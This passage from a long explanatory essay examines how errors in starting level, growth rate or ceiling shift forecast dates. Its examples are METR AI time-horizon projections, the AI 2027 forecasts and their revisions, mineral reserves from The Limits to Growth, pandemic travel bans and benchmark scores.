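The two errors are equal when the milestone is about 3.5 doublings away, or 11 or 12 times today's value. For closer milestones, the error in the level matters more.

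That crossing point depends on how badly the forecaster has misjudged the rate. If the forecaster knows the doubling time to within 10%, a tenfold level error matters more than the rate error until the milestone is 33 doublings away, or ten billion times today's value. Rate errors dominate AI forecasts because the two candidate doubling times differ by almost a factor of two.

### Errors in forecasts of other technologies

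Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how such errors grow in practice. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it falls by an average amount, plus or minus a random shock. The shocks don't cancel out the following year. If costs fall too little one year, the next year's fall starts from a higher level. In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to

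τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of yearly changes the forecaster used to estimate the rate. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from the error in the estimated rate. They are equal when τ equals m, so once a forecast reaches further forward than its data reach back, the uncertain rate is the bigger problem.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals, from various dates in the past. They made over 6,000 forecasts, each using six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew much as the formula predicts as the forecasts looked further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as its simplest version predicts. Good and bad years each tended to come in runs, and when Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the fit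 was close.

Their central forecast for solar panels was that prices would keep falling about 10% a year, as they had since 1980. By their figures, one standard deviation in the forecast for 2030, made from prices up to 2013, is a factor of 2.8 in either direction, or about ten years of progress at that rate. They gave a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. A typical shock equaled roughly three-quarters of a year's progress, whether the technology improved quickly or slowly. Faster growth reduces the time shift from a fixed multiplier, but it doesn't reduce the shift from these shocks in the same way.

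A forecaster's real errors are probably larger than these. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole records, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Nobody forecasting at the time could have known which ones to drop. If time horizons behave like costs, the uncertain growth rate becomes the larger source of error after about 2029 for forecasts based on the fast trend that began in 2024, and after about 2033 for those based on the trend since 2019.

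### If growth slows with compute

A forecast that uses today's correct growth rate can also turn out wrong if the rate later changes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects how time horizons would grow if AI companies could no longer increase their compute as quickly.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may get harder to find. Under those assumptions, algorithmic efficiency soon settles into growing in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If companies also split their compute between training and experiments in a constant ratio, then

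growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of total research compute

Compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so c must have been roughly constant too. It could in principle change as models improve, but if it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Each family contains models of different sizes that developers trained with nearly the same algorithms, so differences in horizon should come from compute alone. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The slope was about 0.45, so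 ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They did not consider this decisive, because it covered only two families and the line flattened somewhat at the top. They also inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does.

For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay for month-long tasks would be seven years. When they also built the flattening into the model, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

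These dates already look too late. METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from there, models would complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability by the spring of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. A slowdown in 2028 would then affect only longer tasks or stricter reliability levels.

The assumption that experiments are the only bottleneck in research also looks weaker than it did in 2025. Whitfill and colleagues tested a case where the number of human researchers mattered too, and found that halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But they left out AI systems that do research, which METR considers the main cause of the current speed-up at Anthropic. Whitfill and colleagues had said their model would stop applying if AI began to drive its own progress without more compute.

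### A fixed factor costs more after a slowdown

When the growth rate changes, the delay from a fixed multiplier depends on when the extra doublings take place. Suppose a time horizon doubles every four months for the next two years, which is six doublings, and every 12 months after that. The table shows the delay if a milestone turns out to need a time horizon ten times longer than it seemed to.

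| Original distance | Original arrival | Arrival if ten times further | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 doublings | 8 months | 21 months | 13 months |
| 5 doublings | 20 months | 52 months | 32 months |
| 8 doublings | 48 months | 88 months | 40 months |

In the first row, all the extra doublings happen during the fast period. In the second, the original milestone would have arrived just before the slowdown, but most of the extra doublings happen after the slowdown. In the third, they all happen after the slowdown, and the tenfold factor delays the milestone three times as long as in the first.

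This is why, in the compute forecast, the slowdown delays the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is a few times shorter, so more of the growth it needs to reach a given length happens after the slowdown. Dismissing a factor of ten as "only a year" assumes that growth in that year will be as fast as it is now.

### If each doubling takes less time than the last

Growth can also be faster than exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before: 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24. The first five doublings take 16 months instead of 20. If the milestone turns out to be ten times higher, the extra 3.3 doublings take only seven months, compared with 13 at a constant rate.

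| Each doubling takes | Time for 5 doublings | Delay if ten times further | Time for 20 doublings | Delay if ten times further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 24 months | 24 months | 229 months | 100 months |
| as long as the last | 20 months | 13 months | 80 months | 13 months |
| 5% less | 18 months | 10 months | 51 months | 4 months |
| 10% less | 16 months | 7 months | 35 months | 1 month |

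If each doubling takes less time than the last, a fixed multiplier shifts the forecast date less the further out the forecast goes. But the date becomes very sensitive to how quickly the doubling time shrinks, which is harder to measure than the doubling time itself.

The four-month curve with 10% shrinkage has an odd property. The doubling times add up to 40 months even if there are infinitely many of them, so the quantity becomes infinite after 40 months. Mathematicians call growth of this kind hyperbolic. It happens when the growth rate rises with some power b of the quantity itself, and the formula is

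x(t) = x0 / (1 − t/T)^(1/b)

where T is the time at which the curve reaches infinity. Each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the last, so 10% shrinkage corresponds to a b of about 0.15. If b is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. On a hyperbolic curve, a milestone M that turns out to be k times further away arrives later by

delay = T × (x0/M)^b × (1 − k^(−b))

which shrinks as M grows.

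That formula applies when the forecaster has the curve right but has set the milestone too low. If today's AI systems are instead ten times less capable than people think, and the doubling time depends on capability, they still have to go through slower doublings that people thought were finished. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, those extra doublings take about 17 months and delay every milestone by that much. So a shrinking doubling time shortens the delay from some tenfold errors and lengthens it from others.

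World economic output is the best-known case of a hyperbolic trend. A report by Open Philanthropy describes a curve fitted to data from 10,000 BCE onward, in which output approaches infinity by 2047. The growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children, and the loop stopped. Since then, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. A hyperbolic trend lasts only as long as the feedback behind it, so it can end long before it reaches a physical limit. Open Philanthropy argues that AI systems could restart the loop by taking the place of the extra people.

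### AI 2027 and its successors

The most widely read forecast to use shrinking doubling times is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the models behind that date. It estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

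The simpler of their two models extends METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would be exponential, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. They argued that doubling times might get shorter because going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one day to two.

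The two forecasters disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was ten years of work and Jurkovic's was six weeks, a difference of about 80-fold. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that difference adds 28 months to the forecast. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it adds only eight. Both forecasters got a median date of 2027 from this model, which also included a speed-up from AI research assistants.

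Critics attacked both the shape of the curve and the calculations. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028, whatever length of task a superhuman coder needs. Such a curve also can't be distinguished from a constant growth rate in time to be useful, using data with errors of a factor of two. In the table above, the two are less than four months apart after five doublings, though almost four years apart after 20.

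The calculations also contained mistakes. A bug in the second model exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before full automation, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that it moved the median by about nine months. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that addressing the bugs and weaknesses two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, found in the simpler model moved its median from August 2027 to November 2029. That is a bigger change than a tenfold error in the horizon would have made at the assumed growth rate.

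AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both models in December 2025. It defends the infinite horizon by arguing that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which no finite horizon can describe. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish when, or how fast the doubling times will shrink.

Cotra gave a more practical reason in March 2026. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, but people already split year-long projects into pieces that take weeks. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might plan the work while others carried it out, and together they could keep making progress on a project of any size. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

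With the settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, replacing doubling times that shrink with a plain exponential, and changing nothing else, delayed the forecast for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months instead of a slower one brought the forecast back to 2030, even with the plain exponential. Kokotajlo was reluctant to treat the recent speed-up as evidence that doubling times were shrinking, because other benchmarks had sped up too, and he didn't expect those to follow the same kind of curve.

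A few months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary for full automation of coding, from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The lower requirement accounts for about six months of that shift if the doubling time stays at four months, and for less if the doublings get shorter. Most of the shift therefore came from other changes, chiefly the faster rate.

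By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement about the trend's shape could lead to "vastly different predictions". They began to rely more on other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers and how fast AI companies' revenue grows. With these measures, forecasters don't have to decide what horizon is enough, but they still have to assume a growth rate.

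METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given that less than a 4% chance. All of them now think that an AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

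The new forecast depends less on the shape of the curve than the old ones did, because only a few doublings are left and different curves can't diverge much over them. Three simple extrapolations that include no further speed-up give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while the full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold figure, gives February 2027. The forecast now depends more on whether METR has measured the current pace correctly.

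### How recent forecasts have done

Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 failed partly because of the level and partly because of the growth rate. The long-run trend would have given a little under 20 hours, and she raised her forecast in case the faster recent trend continued. She gave a 20% chance of a horizon below 15 hours.

On that path, the horizon would have been six or seven hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, but METR measured 12. In March, she raised her forecast for the end of the year to over 100 hours, more than four times the original. The higher starting point accounts for a factor of almost two, and faster growth accounts for the rest. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours in February becomes about 96 hours by the end of December, so her revised rate was close to the one METR has since reported.

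In October, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace of progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

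| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

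Todd blames his forecasting errors mainly on getting the growth rate wrong. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. The new rate continued. His compromise was reasonable, but its error was certain to grow with every doubling, whichever rate held. He also misread percentages. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4%, a comparable improvement later would take it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

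He did better on the 80% time horizon. He predicted it would reach six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought this was on track. Even that may be too low. If the horizon was three hours in April and has doubled every 3.6 months since, it will be about 14 hours by the end of December.

*AI 2027* was too fast on most measures but closer than most slower forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario was too slow on revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The AI Futures Project had put revenue growth at about fourfold a year, and at that rate the scenario was less than five months behind actual revenue. The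 AI-driven speed-up that the AI Futures Project infers from METR's report is also five months ahead of the scenario.

The worst misses were in mathematics, where many forecasters had no trend to extend. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and finding new solutions.

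Todd's comparison covers a period in which growth sped up, so it was bound to favor the forecasters who expected fast progress. It can't show that they understood the causes better or that they will do as well if growth slows. Farmer and Lafond found a slight error in the opposite direction for forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, where technologies tended to improve a little more slowly than their past rates implied.

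## What does a fixed multiplier do when growth has a ceiling?

Slower growth only delays milestones, but a ceiling on growth may put some of them out of reach. With a ceiling, a factor of two can delay a milestone by one doubling time, delay it by six, or prevent it from ever being reached, depending on how close the milestone is to the ceiling and on what the factor multiplies.

### The logistic curve

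The standard model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic equation:

dx/dt = r × x × (1 − x/K)

The left side is the speed at which x grows, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate while x is still small. For an animal population, K is the size that the available resources can just sustain, according to the university notes *The Logistic Equation*. Far below the ceiling, the bracket is almost one, so growth is nearly exponential. The growth rate falls to half of r at half the ceiling, and to a tenth of r at nine-tenths of the ceiling.

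Lumen Learning's *Essential Concepts* gives the solution:

x(t) = x0 × K × e^(rt) / (K − x0 + x0 × e^(rt))

This is easier to understand after some rearranging:

x/(K − x) = x0/(K − x0) × 2^(t/D)

The left side now compares the amount reached with the room that remains. That ratio doubles every D years from beginning to end, even while x itself levels off. D equals ln 2 divided by r, which is the doubling time when x is small. Setting x equal to a milestone L and solving for t gives the time it takes to get there:

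t = D × log2[ L(K − x0) / (x0(K − L)) ]

Suppose the ceiling is 100, the quantity starts at 0.1 and the early doubling time is one year. The quantity reaches 1 after 3.3 years, 50 after 10 years and 99 after 16.6 years, but never quite reaches 100. An exponential curve with the same start and doubling time would pass 100 after just under 10 years.

### Halving the start, the growth rate or the output

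On an exponential curve, halving the starting amount is equivalent to halving the output at every later date, but on a logistic curve the two changes have very different effects.

Dividing only the starting amount by k leaves the ceiling where it was. The quantity takes longer to get going and then follows the same path. The delay is

D × log2[ (kK − x0) / (K − x0) ]

and since L doesn't appear in it, every milestone slips by the same amount. If the starting amount is small compared with the ceiling, this is almost exactly the exponential rule, D × log2(k). If the quantity in the example started at 20 instead of 0.1, halving the start would cost 1.17 years instead of 1.

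Dividing the growth rate by k multiplies every waiting time by k. This again leaves the ceiling unchanged, but it delays distant milestones more than near ones.

Dividing the whole output by k lowers the ceiling as well, to K/k. For the output to reach L, the underlying process has to reach kL, and the delay is

D × log2[ k(K − L) / (K − kL) ]

The table gives the delay from halving each of the three in the example.

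| Milestone | Original arrival | Half the starting amount | Half the growth rate | Half the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 years | 1.0 year | 3.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 10 | 6.8 years | 1.0 year | 6.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 25 | 8.4 years | 1.0 year | 8.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 1.0 year | 9.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 49 | 9.9 years | 1.0 year | 9.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 50 | 10.0 years | 1.0 year | 10.0 years | never |

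The economist Zvi Griliches used a similar division to explain why some parts of the United States took up hybrid seed corn long before others. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to each area and described the differences with three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it spread and where it leveled off. Some areas started late because breeders had not yet developed hybrids that suited them, or because seed producers had not yet moved in. A late start only moves an area's curve to the right, while a low ceiling means some of its farmland never switches. Griliches (1960) reported the same S-shape for farm machines such as corn pickers and balers, and noted that doctors take up new drugs in a similar way.

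### Why the exponential rule fails near a ceiling

The exponential rule works because the underlying process keeps doubling at the same pace after it passes the original milestone. If the output is half of what people thought, one more doubling makes up the loss. Near a ceiling, that extra doubling is slow or impossible. To deliver an output of 40, the process in the example has to go from 40 to 80, growing at well under its early rate for most of that distance, and it would have to reach 100 to deliver 50.

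A forecaster could easily miss this because the exponential rule is accurate for small values. In the example, someone who checked the rule at 1 and 10 would find delays of 1.0 and 1.2 years and might reasonably trust it at 49. A rough safeguard is to check whether kL, the milestone multiplied by k, is at most half the ceiling K. If it is, the rule is wrong by less than one doubling time. This check requires some idea of where the ceiling is, which early data may not show.

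### Finite resources

A mine or an oil field has a different kind of ceiling, because it limits the total that people can ever take out. Bartlett, who gave the example of bacteria filling a bottle, recalled a letter to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado, about population growth in the valley. The writer saw no problem, because the valley had 15 times as much open space as developed land. At that ratio, the developed area can double four times before it fills the valley.

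To work out how long a resource will last, Bartlett assumed that use grows at a steady rate until the last of the stock is gone and then drops to zero. He thought this extreme assumption was worth examining because it matched the aims of an economy that treats any slowdown in growth as a failure. If people use an amount u0 this year and their use grows at a rate g, then after t years they are using u0 × e^(gt) a year. Adding up that use from now until year T gives

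total used = (u0/g) × (e^(gT) − 1)

The resource runs out when this total equals the stock R. Solving for T gives the formula in Bartlett's appendix:

T = (1/g) × ln(gR/u0 + 1)

R/u0 is the number of years the stock would last if use stopped growing. If use grows 7% a year, a stock worth 100 years of present use lasts ln(8)/0.07, or about 30 years. A stock five times as large lasts ln(36)/0.07, or about 51 years, so the extra 400 years' worth adds only about 21 years.

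The most famous use of this formula is in *The Limits to Exponential Growth*, a chapter of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. They calculated how long the known reserves of 19 minerals and fuels would last, then repeated the calculation with five times the reserves. The last column of the table below shows the ordinary delay formula's result for a factor of five.

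| Resource | Growth in use per year | Years at constant use | Years at growing use | Years with five times the reserves | Years gained | Delay formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 4.1% | 2,300 | 111 | 150 | 39 | 39 |
| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 | 95 | 154 | 59 | 62 |
| Aluminum | 6.4% | 100 | 31 | 55 | 24 | 25 |
| Copper | 4.6% | 36 | 21 | 48 | 27 | 35 |
| Petroleum | 3.9% | 31 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 41 |
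| Gold | 4.1% | 11 | 9 | 29 | 20 | 39 |

The delay formula is nearly exact for coal but gives twice the correct delay for gold. Bartlett's bacteria quadrupled their whole space, including the part they had already filled. New reserves multiply only what is left in the ground, which matters when people have already used much of the original stock. Even so, the new reserves more than triple gold's remaining life and lengthen coal's by only about a third, because coal had more than six doublings of use ahead of it and gold had about half of one.

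#### Prices and substitutes

Economists usually object that neither the growth rate nor the stock stays fixed. As a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less of it or switch to something else. The higher price also makes poorer ores worth mining, which adds to the reserves. According to the website Resilience, economists including Robert Solow, Milton Friedman and Julian Simon published rebuttals of the book that missed its core arguments.

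The book included prices and substitutes in a more detailed model. For a resource like chromium, with reserves that would last 400 years at constant use, costs in the model stayed low at first while mining technology improved. Then the price rose steeply and users turned to other metals. After 125 years, about 5% of the original supply remained, at a prohibitive cost. Doubling the reserves delayed this point by only 20 years, to year 145.

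But the modelers still had to say how much chromium there was in total, and known reserves are a poor guide to that. Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth* points out that, by the 1972 figures, lead, mercury, silver, tin and zinc would have run out before the end of the century even without growth in use. A review on Jean-Marc Jancovici's website, also called *The limits to growth*, replies that the table only recorded what people knew at the time and was not a forecast. It adds that oil reserves in 1970 would have lasted about 30 years at the rate of use then, while those in the early 2000s would have lasted about 40 years at a higher rate. At the 1970 rate, the original reserves would have been gone by 2001, so almost all of the oil in the later figure must have been added to known reserves after 1970.

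The oil figures support the economists on this point. Bartlett's formula correctly gives the small gain from a single fivefold increase in a fixed stock, but oil companies kept adding to their reserves, and a growing multiplier can keep pace with exponential use for a long time. This doesn't refute the book's own conclusion that most of these resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially.

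### Epidemics

An epidemic has a ceiling because it runs out of people to infect. Governments can try to reduce the starting amount by cutting the number of infected people who arrive from abroad, or to reduce the growth rate by cutting transmission within the country.

*Strategies for mitigating an influenza pandemic* (Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues, 2006) compared such measures by simulating every person in Great Britain and the United States, with their households, schools, workplaces and journeys. In the paper's global model, infections grew tenfold every 12.5 days, a doubling time of 3.8 days. The paper then assumed that border controls stopped most infected travelers from day 30 of the pandemic.

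| Cut in imported infections | Delay by the exponential rule | Delay of the US peak in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 99% | 3.6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 99.9% | 5.4 weeks | 6 weeks |

The simple rule comes close to the result of a very detailed simulation. Ferguson and colleagues explain that result the same way, saying that a tenfold cut in visitors helps only until infections abroad have grown tenfold. Travel to and from Hong Kong fell by 80% during the 2003 SARS outbreak, a cut that a little over two doublings of infections would offset.

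Models of later outbreaks give similar results. Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011), in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, fitted a model to the spread of swine flu from Mexico. They found that the 40% drop in air travel had delayed the virus's arrival in other countries by less than three days on average, and that a 90% drop would have delayed it by about two weeks. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 days for COVID-19. At that rate, the exponential rule gives a delay of 14 days for a 90% cut in travel. In their model, the cut delayed China's epidemic by no more than two weeks.

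The one direct observation comes from the 2001–2002 flu season, when international flights to and from the United States fell by 27% and deaths peaked about two weeks late, according to the review *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*. A 27% cut offsets less than half a doubling, so by the rule, the delay should have been only a few days. But flu seasons peak at different times anyway, and we can't tell from a single winter how much of the delay came from the drop in flights.

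Cases that arrive before a ban also limit its effect, since the ban can't reduce them. Wynberg, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect of South Africa travel restrictions in November 2021*, studied the Dutch ban on flights from South Africa after scientists there discovered the Omicron variant. Assuming that 12% of infections still got through, mostly on indirect flights, they estimated that the ban delayed the 10,000th Dutch case by 14 days. Closing the indirect routes as well would have made it 21 days, and starting two days earlier would have added one more. If each case had infected two others instead of 1.3, the delay would have been negligible, because faster growth makes up any fixed cut sooner.

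#### How many people catch the disease

In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

where R0 is the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The number of imported cases doesn't appear in the equation, as long as it is small. With Chinazzi and colleagues' R0 of 2.57, about 90% of people are eventually infected, whether ten cases arrive in the first week or a hundred. Halving transmission lowers the share to about 41%.

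More realistic models show the same difference. In Ferguson and colleagues' simulation, 68% of people caught the flu when R0 was 2.0 and 55% when it was 1.7. At an R0 of 2.0, promptly isolating 90% of the sick reduced the share of the population who fell ill from 34% to 27%, or about 21 million fewer patients in the United States. By contrast, *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza* (Mateus, Otete and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 23 studies and found that travel restrictions reduced new cases by less than 3%.

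Cutting transmission also delays the peak longer than cutting travel does. Chinazzi and colleagues expected China's epidemic to peak in late April or early May 2020 if nothing changed. A 25% cut in transmission, combined with travel restrictions, moved the projected peak to late June, a delay of about two months. A 90% cut in travel alone delayed it by two weeks at most. If transmission fell by half, new infections would never exceed one per thousand people a day.

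#### When fewer arrivals change the outcome

A large enough cut in arrivals can still change the outcome, because the epidemic abroad has a ceiling too. If a country would otherwise receive 20,000 infected visitors over the whole pandemic, a 99% cut leaves 200, and an outbreak is practically certain. For a small island that would have received 200, the same cut leaves two. If each has a one-in-three chance of starting an outbreak, the island has a 44% chance of avoiding one.

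In *Small islands and pandemic influenza*, Eichner, Schwehm and colleagues (2009) applied a more careful version of this calculation to 17 Pacific island countries and territories. With 99% fewer travelers and an R0 of 1.5, six of the 17 would probably escape the pandemic. For the world as a whole, *Controlling Pandemic Flu* found that flights would have to fall by at least 95% before total cases dropped significantly.

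The delay can also depart from the logarithmic rule at this extreme. One study in the review of nonpharmaceutical measures put the average delay before a country exports its first case at 5.3 days for an 80% travel restriction, 11.7 days for 90% and 131.7 days for 99%. Under that rule, going from 90% to 99% should double the delay, but it grew elevenfold. This is probably because, with so few travelers, the epidemic often peaks before an infected person happens to leave, so infections never grow enough to make up for the cut in travel.

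### Percentage scores

A test score can't go above 100%, so it can't keep growing exponentially. If a model's score starts at 2% and doubles each year, it reaches 64% after five years, and extending the trend one more year gives an impossible 128%. A forecaster who instead assumes a steady gain in percentage points will predict much too little growth at the start.

The odds of success are a better measure when growth follows a logistic curve. With K set to 100%, the odds are x/(K − x), the number of right answers for each wrong one. They have no upper limit, and on a logistic curve they double at regular intervals. The table shows how one doubling of the odds changes different scores.

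| Score | Odds | Score after the odds double | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 3.9% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 80% | 4 | 89% | 44% |
| 90% | 9 | 94.7% | 47% |
| 98% | 49 | 99% | 49% |

Doubling the odds almost doubles a low score, but it barely changes a high score and almost halves the error rate there. The error rate therefore measures progress well near the top of a test and poorly near the bottom, while the odds measure it well at both ends.

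A forecasting error can look small or large depending on the measure. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, and they reached 94%. That score is about three times the prediction, but the odds of a correct answer were 33 times as high, which is about five doublings.

The fixed-delay rule applies again once forecasters measure success in odds. A model with a quarter of another's odds is two doublings behind at every score. It scores 50% when the better model scores 80%, and 92% when the better model scores 98%. METR's time horizon has the same advantage. In its formula, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, so each doubling of the horizon h multiplies the odds on every task by the same number. The horizon can keep doubling after the score on a given set of tasks has leveled off.

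#### Faulty questions and lucky guesses

A multiplier on the percentage itself lowers the ceiling. Suppose 10% of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, so a model's overall score is nine-tenths of its score on the sound questions. Suppose also that its odds of a correct answer on the sound questions double every year. The faulty questions delay a score of 50% by only four months, but they delay 80% by a year and 89% by three and a half years, and the model never reaches 95%. Odds calculated from the published scores would level off at nine to one. A reader might conclude that the model had stopped improving, even though its error rate on the sound questions was still halving every year.

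Guessing causes a similar distortion at the bottom of the scale. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, so its odds start at one to three and hardly rise at first as it learns. Subtracting the guessing score from the numerator gives odds of (p − 0.25)/(1 − p) for a score of p, which again double steadily if the model's knowledge follows a logistic curve. Both corrections require the forecaster to know the true top and bottom of the scale, and an error in either matters mainly near the ends of the range.

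## Can the data show whether a ceiling is near?

You can estimate a ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve to the data so far and seeing where it levels off, but the estimate is poor until the quantity is about halfway to its ceiling. In February 2026, three researchers fitted such a curve to AI time horizons, and within two weeks METR had measured a model far above the ceiling their curve implied.

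### Why the early data look alike

Compare a logistic curve with the exponential curve that matches its early growth. If x is the height of the logistic curve on some date, E the height of the exponential and K the ceiling, then

x/E = 1 − x/K

A logistic curve falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 10% lower at 10%. Its growth rate falls by the same percentage, so a doubling time that starts at 3.6 months has lengthened to only four months when the curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling. The curve then reaches half the ceiling in just 11 more months.

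Solving the equation for the ceiling gives K = xE/(E − x). When x and E are close, the formula divides by a very small number, and a slight error in either one changes the answer enormously. Suppose the trend in earlier models predicts a time horizon of 100 hours for the next one:

| Measured horizon | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 50 hours | 100 hours |
| 80 hours | 400 hours |
| 90 hours | 900 hours |
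| 95 hours | 1,900 hours |
| 99 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 100 hours or more | none |

METR's choice of tasks alone can shift a measured horizon by a factor of two. If the true value is 80 hours, METR might measure 40, which implies a ceiling of 67 hours, or 160, which implies no ceiling. Using several models reduces the noise, but the trend line also has errors. METR says it didn't fit a logistic curve to its data partly because small differences can lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

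### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, used some 35,000 fits to simulated data to measure the error in estimated ceilings. They found that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. But a quantity that has reached half its ceiling can double only once more, so a reliable estimate comes late. METR's data are also far less accurate than this requires. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of the confidence interval was twelve times the bottom.

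In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) drew on more than 15,000 of his own fits and warned that fitting programs also tend to put the ceiling too low, especially when the data are noisy. To compensate, he ran several fits with different weights on the data and kept the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

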